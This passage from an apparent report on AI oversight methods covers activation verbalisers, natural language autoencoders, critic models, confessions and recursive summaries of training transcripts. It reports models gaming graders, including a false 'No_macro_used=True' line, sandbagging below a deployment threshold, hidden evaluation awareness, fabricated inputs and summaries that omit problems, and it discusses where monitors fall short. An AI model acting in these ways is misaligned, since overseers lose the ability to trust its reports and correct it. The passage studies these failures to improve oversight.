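### Answers that come from the verbaliser

A verbaliser is itself a language model with a large store of facts. Suppose a target model processes the words "the currency of Japan" and the verbaliser outputs "yen". The target's activations may have contained the answer, or only the question, which the verbaliser then answered from its own store of facts.

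Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of factual question that earlier studies had used. A LatentQA verbaliser based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64 per cent, as did the same base model given only the text, without activations. With Ministral, the text-only version did better, at 68 per cent compared with the verbaliser's 61.

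They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This method scored 82 per cent on questions about currencies, compared with 78 per cent for the verbaliser reading the same layer. The activations hold enough of the input for a verbaliser to recover the question and answer it by itself. Verbalisers may not work this way, but a high score on such questions can't rule it out.

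A stricter test needs facts that only the target has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with details such as favourite foods and sports, and trained the target on their biographies. When the details fitted the stereotypes associated with a person's name, the verbaliser gave the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time. That fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and to zero when the details were made-up words. They also taught the invented biographies to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should then have had nothing to report, but this one gave the favourite food from the biographies in 45 per cent of cases. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target.

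Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a shuffled set of this kind. Accuracy on models with public weights rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with it, and reached 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5. Because the prompt contained only a name and the details were shuffled, some of this information must have come from the target. However, the targets could answer open questions about these people more than 80 per cent of the time, so asking them would have revealed far more. Verbalisers are mainly useful for information that a model won't disclose or was never asked for. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in both the LatentQA conversations and the word-prediction task, and still lists text reconstruction as one reason these models are hard to evaluate.

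### Descriptions that have to reconstruct the activation

Question-answering verbalisers need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer for most activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which avoid this problem by scoring a description on whether another model can reconstruct the activation from it.

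The method uses two models that start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and outputs its estimate of the activation, ĥ. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions it gets. The overall score compares the average error with that of always guessing the average activation:

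fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / average error of that guess)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The two models could develop a private code, in which odd wording stands for something a human reader wouldn't guess. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning. The verbaliser could also score well by quoting the input text, since an activation depends on the text before it. It does this to some extent, but it can't copy everything because the training texts were longer than the descriptions.

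A third model also influenced the descriptions. Untrained copies of the target produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. They say this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of these summaries persists in the finished descriptions. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A reader could easily take the confident prose for Claude's own, but some of the phrasing comes from another model's guesses about what such thoughts would be like.

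The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean royal records, the verbaliser named a particular historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. All these measurements concern claims about the input, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the measurements don't show how often claims about the model's reasoning are false.

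### Steering the model with an edited description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing it should change what the model does. This can be tested because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activations at that point. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

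That edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

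This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on the representation of the reward. It is less direct evidence that the verbaliser extracted this information from the activation, because the reconstructor can turn any text into numbers. A person could write "even numbers are rewarded" without looking at an activation, make the same edit and perhaps get a similar effect. Testing this would be a stricter control than a random change. The behaviour is also fragile, since it depends on the size of the stated reward and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

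### Privileged access

A verbaliser often begins as a copy of the model it describes. This might help if models have privileged access to themselves, meaning they can use information about their own workings that an outside observer doesn't have. Whether they have this access also matters for interviews and the endorsement test, which both rely on what a model outputs about itself.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, argue that models can learn about themselves by introspection. In their test, which has become standard, researchers record a target model's behaviour, then train both the target and a different model on the same records to predict what the target will do. Both have the same outside evidence, so if the target predicts itself better, it may be drawing on something the other model lacks.

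*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from behaviour to internal workings. In one task, the explainer had to describe features of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a certain kind of text. One that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, might be described as "city names". The table gives two scores out of 100. The first, for features held out of training, is a language model's rating of how closely the description matched a reference. The second, for whole activations, is the correlation between the real activity and the activity that another model predicted from the description.

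| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to align its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that step | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

A copy of the target model explained the target's features better than a model nearly nine times its size did, which supports the idea of privileged access. But closely related models did about as well on held-out features, and the larger model improved greatly once its activations had been mapped onto the target's. The advantage seems to come more from having similar activations than from being the same model, so an overseer could use a closely related model as the verbaliser with little loss.

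In two other tasks, the explainer had to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. In the first, the researchers replaced one of Qwen's activations and asked the explainer what Qwen would then answer. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 64 per cent of the time, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B 54 per cent. In the second, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, and the gap was larger, at 83 per cent for Qwen and 58 per cent for Llama. Without training, Qwen scored only 5 per cent on the first task and 9 per cent on the second. In the hint task, it predicted a change in its answer 8.6 per cent of the time, although about half of the answers did change.

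The figures for untrained models matter most for the endorsement test. If a final text says that a hint decided the model's answer, the model's agreement is weak evidence unless someone has trained the model to answer this kind of question and measured the result. Such training also changes the weights, so the trained model is no longer quite the one it explains. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and use "self-explaining" in a looser sense.

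*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by contrast, tested 21 models with public weights and found no evidence of privileged access. It also identifies a weakness in the standard comparison. A model may predict itself better than another model does without introspecting, simply because the two differ in their training data or general tendencies. The close scores of the Llama siblings in the table fit this objection.

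Results from 2026 are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much explanations of a model's behaviour help a separate model predict that behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones. Access to their written reasoning could account for part of this advantage in reasoning models, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The paper also notes that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access when the task involved hints, but Li, Guo and colleagues later did.

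The tasks differ too much to support a general conclusion. Any advantage a model has in explaining itself appears to depend on the kind of question and the training, and may be small compared with what another model can learn from many examples. A developer who wants to rely on a model's explanations of itself would have to compare them with another model's explanations of it for that kind of question.

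### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release checks. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training transcript in which the model was asked to write a script without macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). The model used a macro anyway, put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script, and didn't explain why. The verbaliser described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

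The transcript shows that the model broke the rule and that the line is false. The claim that it meant to mislead a grader comes from the verbaliser. The steering experiment with rewards supports the idea that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but it used Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting, so it doesn't confirm this reading of Mythos Preview. Someone who saw only the script might also guess that the line was there to fool a checker. A useful control would be to give a model the transcript without the activations and ask it to describe the author's reasoning. If it gave the same explanation, the activations would have added little.

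One case in the audit of Opus 4.6 has better support. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed one for the tool's 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph didn't confirm that interpretation.

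They also looked for unspoken evaluation awareness, in which a model treats a situation as a test without saying so in writing. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any token referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work were counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

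Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so if one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The comparison with real work is therefore essential, but 50 transcripts is a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of 2 in 50 runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so evaluations with rates only slightly above 5 per cent may not differ from ordinary use.

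The count rose and fell as the researchers expected when they made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from test awareness. More realistic prompts also give the verbaliser fewer clues, so we can't tell from that result whether the model or the verbaliser recognised the test. Steering adds a known direction to the activations. The resulting change in the count shows that the verbaliser can detect that direction, but not that the model would have used it in an ordinary run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the count only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model was 20 per cent sure.

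The method also missed cases. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the verbaliser detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 wrote it down. The suspicion was missing from the descriptions even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

### When a reading is evidence about the model

A verbaliser's description fails the source test in the same way as a commercial reasoning summary. The swap test is more informative. A tester keeps the question and the verbaliser fixed and replaces the activations with ones from a model that has learned different facts. If the description changes to match, the activations are supplying the content. The experiments with shuffled biographies work this way, and the older verbalisers mostly failed them.

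Outside the laboratory, a verbaliser's description is most convincing when the text gives no reason to expect it and other evidence then confirms it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They found such examples in the data, and that finding holds even if the verbaliser was guessing.

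Direct questions make guessing more likely. If an auditor asks whether the model suspects that it is being tested, the question suggests an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10 per cent. Descriptions written without a question avoid this problem, but people still choose which activations to read. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so nobody can describe every activation in a long transcript, and the choice of layer also matters. Researchers then choose which excerpts to publish. An auditor could state in advance which tokens and layer they will read, and report how many descriptions did not support the finding.

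When a verbaliser starts as a copy of its target, it is harder to tell evidence from guesswork. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training, and tested automated auditors on it. The target's training data included invented documents about these errors, supposedly written by researchers at Oxford. The verbaliser's own training data didn't include these documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even in response to general prompts. Because the verbaliser started from the target's weights, the name may have come from information already stored in them.

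The discovery was still useful to the auditor, because the stored knowledge came from the target. It is weaker evidence that the target was drawing on the study when it gave a particular answer. The output of a verbaliser at a later layer never mentioned reward models, which suggests that the activations had some influence and that the name did not come from the copied weights alone. The auditor could test this further by feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 into the verbaliser whose output named the study. If the name still appeared, it would be coming from the verbaliser.

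## Critic models, and the human verdicts that rest on them

A critic model looks for faults in an answer, a piece of code or a report, and a person may rely on its findings when deciding whether the work is acceptable. Overseers can often check these findings, which is seldom possible with a description of a model's activations. OpenAI began training critics because the people who rate model outputs miss many faults. Models trained on those ratings can therefore learn to produce work that only looks good.

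### Self-critique in 2022

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used human demonstrations to train language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, critique the summary and rewrite it, all with one set of weights. Because the same model wrote both summaries and critiques, any information it could draw on when writing a summary should also have been available when it wrote the critique.

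Human raters then listed as many faults as they could find in summaries of long passages. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques by the model, and could copy one into their own list and edit it. When the model had written the summary, unassisted raters found a fault 54 per cent of the time and assisted raters 78 per cent. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Assisted raters might have accepted bad critiques. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time and unassisted raters 27 per cent. The writers considered 71 per cent of the assisted raters' critiques valid, almost the same as the 73 per cent for unassisted raters.

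The model also wrote most of what the assisted raters submitted. They edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they copied and submitted the rest word for word. In Goffman's terms, the model was the author and the raters were the principals, because they chose which critiques to endorse. Their lists were therefore not independent human opinions.

Saunders and colleagues also measured a gap between what a model can detect and what its critiques convey. They chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. The first method used the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, and a person decided whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was. If the first method picks better answers than the second, the model has information about their quality that its critiques leave out.

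Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models. They suggest that the model may have recognised a rater's writing style and guessed that this rater's summaries tended to have flaws, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had a specific objection and failed to write it. Still, an overseer can collect both the rating and the critique. If the model rates a safety report as probably flawed but its critique contains no serious objection, someone should look further.

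### CriticGPT

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it from a GPT-4 model with reinforcement learning. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

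The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it found the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it reported invented or trivial faults, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted bugs were essential because contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on comparisons of those critiques performed much worse.

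A critic that lists more problems finds more real bugs, but it also invents more. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. Every word in the chosen critique comes from CriticGPT, so it passes the source test. But its length depends partly on λ, which a person sets. A reader who sees six complaints instead of two and concludes that the code is worse may be reacting to that setting.

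On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. In another condition, reviewers started from a critique written by CriticGPT. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's alone and contained fewer invented or trivial faults, though still more than those of people working alone. The reviewers mostly kept or deleted the critic's comments, and less often edited them or added their own. They therefore acted largely as a filter, and filtering can't add faults that the critic missed.

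The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave supposedly flawless answers a similarly poor rating only 6 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers, and some from the critique persuading the rater.

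A smaller discrepancy concerns which critiques were compared. The paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's in 63 per cent of cases. Unless both comparisons happened to produce the same number, one description is wrong.

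### What a critic does to the human verdict

More recent studies have looked at whether people correct an AI reviewer or follow it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. The assistant did a similar job to CriticGPT, though it wasn't a trained critic in the same sense. It searched the web for evidence about a sentence from a Gemini model, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

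The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups of raters. Unassisted raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time when the assistant was right and 61.5 per cent when it was wrong. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgement were right 86 per cent of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the assistant was right and 64.0 per cent when it was wrong, so evidence alone helped less in the first case but did no harm in the second.

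These benefits disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice and were more accurate without help. Evidence alone no longer improved their results, and the full output with a confidence score made those results worse. An organisation that tests its critic on new staff could draw the wrong conclusion about whether it helps experienced staff.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used harder questions, on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion, even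 when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. It wouldn't count as over-reliance by the stricter standard in Jain's study, which requires people to do worse with a wrong assistant than with none, because accuracy didn't fall. Any useful hint will help most when it is correct. But the result means that most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's right answers rather than catching its mistakes. The participants were not experts, and specialists might override the model more often.

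The balance between the gains from AI assistance and the losses from over-reliance can be better on professionals' tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against defendants who fail to respond to a claim. It counts over-reliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on a case that unassisted reviewers got right. There were few such cases for each legal requirement. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones.

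A critic can also make several people's verdicts more alike. In a very small feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI critique of a submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few for a general conclusion, and the narrower range may be chance. If the effect is real, an editor who treats the four ratings as independent will be too confident in them. The study also had an AI infer ratings from the original reviewers' written critiques, and the AI gave 6, 8, 6 and 8. The review behind the 3 evidently didn't make its author's verdict clear, so even a critique written by a single human can be a poor guide to that person's judgement.

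### When one model writes, reviews and revises

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code authors make a change after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments, often with Codex's help. A model may therefore write the code, object to it and fix it, while a person only approves each step.

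A reviewer that shares weights with the model that wrote the code may also share its blind spots, which is the same concern raised by Claude's reviews of Anthropic's assessments. Trębacz and colleagues checked whether the reviewer was easier on Codex's code. Developers acted on 46 per cent of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 per cent for human-written changes. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in a test on known bugs, it found a smaller share of those in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Bugs in Codex's code may be harder to find, or the model may be missing mistakes that it also tends to make.

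In a revision loop, the author model also rewrites its work in response to a critique. The swap test can show how much the critic contributes. Saunders and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing rewrites that followed a critique with rewrites the same model made without one. The results were noisy. Critiques appeared to help only when the system generated several and used the one the model rated most helpful. Generating eight rewrites without a critique and keeping the best may have worked even better. Small models improved little either way. Much of the benefit of a revision loop may come from trying again and selecting the best result. But they measured only whether the answers improved, not how much of their content changed.

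In an invented example, a model judges whether each of 200 safety reports is adequate, reads a critique of each judgement and gives a final verdict. A tester then changes one part of the loop at a time.

| Change to the loop | Final verdicts that differ from the original, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None (simple rerun) | 10 |
| Critic removed, author still asked to revise | 16 |
| Critic replaced by another model | 50 |
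| Author replaced by another model | 24 |

Removing the critic changes only 6 more verdicts than a rerun, which could easily be chance. Replacing the critic changes 50. Someone who ran only the first comparison would credit the verdicts to the author, and someone who ran only the second would credit the critic. Both results make sense if the original critic mostly agreed with the author and the author tends to follow whatever critic it gets. The verdicts match what the author would have reached alone, but a different critic could have led the author to change many of them.

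A tester could confirm this by planting false objections in the critiques the author receives and counting how many it accepts. If the same model is both author and critic, the tester should replace it in one role at a time, since replacing it everywhere would change both at once.

### Confessions

OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own conduct, in an experiment described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a separate report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, a reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's reward.

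In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of writing code that passes the tests and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one can point to the exact line that cheats, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly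 earns more. In an experiment with a deliberately weak judge, the model learned to fool the judge in its answers while its confessions became more accurate.

This argument is stronger for admissions than for denials. To verify "I followed every instruction", the judge has to check the whole answer, which may be as hard as grading it. A model that could predict which violations the judge would miss might deny those and admit the rest. It would then score high on honesty because the researchers would miss the same violations.

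In OpenAI's published example, a model's answer conflicts with its confession. A user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but writes in its confession that the first doesn't appear to have 12 words. The same weights produced both texts, so the source test can't be used to choose between them. Anyone can settle the conflict by counting the words, without deciding which text is the model's view. The model's earlier reasoning also supports the confession, since it included a note that the counts might not be exact.

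The conflict is harder to resolve if the answer is a judgement. A model reviewing a safety report might call the evidence adequate and then confess that it left out two doubts to match the tone the user wanted. The confession is better evidence of how the model wrote the review, because training rewarded the review for many things besides accuracy. But the model may still think the evidence is adequate, since the doubts might be minor. An overseer could show the report and both doubts to fresh instances of the model and see which verdict they give consistently. Until then, the scaffold should pass on the confession with the review, so that the overseer sees the model's objection to its own work.

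Confessions can also leave out motives. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the prompt said that OpenAI wouldn't deploy the model if it scored above 50 per cent. After confession training, the model more often failed to confess fully on this test. In most of these borderline cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

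Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can draw on the internal activations from its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know whether this makes confessions more accurate. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If the model does equally well on both, a confession is in effect an ordinary critique that a different critic could supply. On tests that measured the influence of hints and biases, a monitor with confessions often did worse than one with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. A confession answers the questions in its format, so it may miss misconduct that nobody thought to ask about.

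### Whether it matters who found the fault

Who wrote a criticism matters little when people can check the fault it describes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program is supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checks that the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT's criticism is that someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder. A programmer can confirm this in a minute by trying "/safedir2".

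Checking takes time, however, and an overseer has to decide which comments are worth it. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking each comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Comments are then worth reading if at least about 23 per cent of them are correct, because 60p − 10 − 5(1 − p) is zero when p, the share that are correct, is about 0.23. An overseer can estimate p only from the critic's record.

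Authorship matters more when the critic finds nothing. A report of no serious faults gives the reader nothing specific to check, so its value depends almost entirely on how often that critic misses such faults. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

It also matters for contested judgements, such as whether a paper is original or a safety concern should delay a release. Saunders and colleagues found that even for summaries of short texts, raters agreed on which critique was better only about 75 per cent of the time. They warn that a misleading critique of good work may look the same as a good critique of poor work. On such questions, a reader may reasonably want to know whether a person reached a verdict independently or adopted the critic's.

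Reviewers can make that visible by writing down a verdict before they see the critique and another afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Comparing the two verdicts would also show how often the critic changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

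## Recursive summaries, from whole books to training transcripts

Someone who relies on a critic can usually check the criticism against the work. This is impractical when the work is several hundred thousand transcripts, far more than a person can read or a model can take in at once. Overseers can instead use recursive summarisation, in which software splits the material into parts, a model summarises each part and then summarises groups of those summaries, and the process repeats until one text remains.

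Commercial products shorten one model's reasoning in a single step, but a recursive summariser reads the original text only at the lowest level. At higher levels it reads summaries, so it can't recover anything they left out.

### Judging a book without reading it

OpenAI developed recursive summarisation as a way for people to judge work they had no time to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, paid labellers to write and rate summaries, mostly of novels. A labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour to summarise it, but only minutes to judge one step of a recursive summary.

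The trained model, GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and GPT-3 summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20, and usually needed two more rounds to produce a single summary. A fact from the book therefore usually had to be kept through four rounds of summarising to appear in the final summary. GPT-3 also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, as context, but not the preceding pages.

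Labellers first wrote summaries for GPT-3 to imitate, then compared pairs of its outputs. OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model, then used that model to train GPT-3, much as it later trained CriticGPT. The labellers judged each summary only against the text GPT-3 had just read, which at the upper levels meant other summaries, so a summary could get full marks while repeating an error from a lower level. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book when the inputs were confusing, but GPT-3's short context was one of the obstacles.

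For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. More than 15 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 5 out of 7 and more than 5 per cent scored 6, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from every level.

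GPT-3 made some errors because it read a passage without the surrounding text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but GPT-3 had only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. The summaries also tended to lose details scattered through a book. For example, small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if resentment is a main theme of the book.

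GPT-3 often confused characters, too. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in the crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one of GPT-3's summaries, the person who dies in the crash is called Mo, but Mo later attends a wedding. In its summary of another novel, a brother's fatal overdose appears as two deaths under two names.

Summaries of an AI agent's work could contain the same errors. An agent may delete a file in one part of a transcript and receive the user's permission in another. A series of small evasions may matter only when someone sees them together. A summariser could also attribute a subagent's action to the main agent or count one incident twice.

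### Reviewing a model's training

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a vast number of tasks, and each attempt, or episode, produces a transcript. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Tools running on Opus 4.7 summarised them recursively and scored every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

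Most notably, Opus 4.8 mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had. In roughly 0.1 per cent of episodes, it speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. The review also found that the model recovered reference solutions from a project's version history and made up missing inputs without saying they were missing.

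Random reading would probably have missed the speculation, because at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a person who reads 100 transcripts has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The claim of an increase is weaker than the finding, because Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with what it had "anecdotally found in prior models".

Anthropic also reports that the review found no sign of unexpected coherent goals, and no clear cases of deceptive or highly surprising actions except some aimed at least roughly at solving the task. The strength of these conclusions depends on how often the tools would have missed such behaviour, which Anthropic does not report in the card.

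Another test in the card gives a rough idea of how often Claude models leave important events out of summaries. Anthropic gave models transcripts of coding work with problems such as failing tests or missing features, and asked them to summarise the work as if it were their own. Mythos Preview omitted the important events in 27.6 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 3.7 per cent. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, although the figures give a factor of about 7.5. It describes the drop from Opus 4.7, the summariser in the training review, as almost as large, so Opus 4.7 probably omitted important events in well over 10 per cent of cases. But the request was open-ended and didn't mention problems, so Opus 4.7 may omit much less when its task is to look for concerning behaviour.

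### Monitoring customers

Anthropic has published more detail about how it monitors computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Some misuse can't be detected from a single request. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

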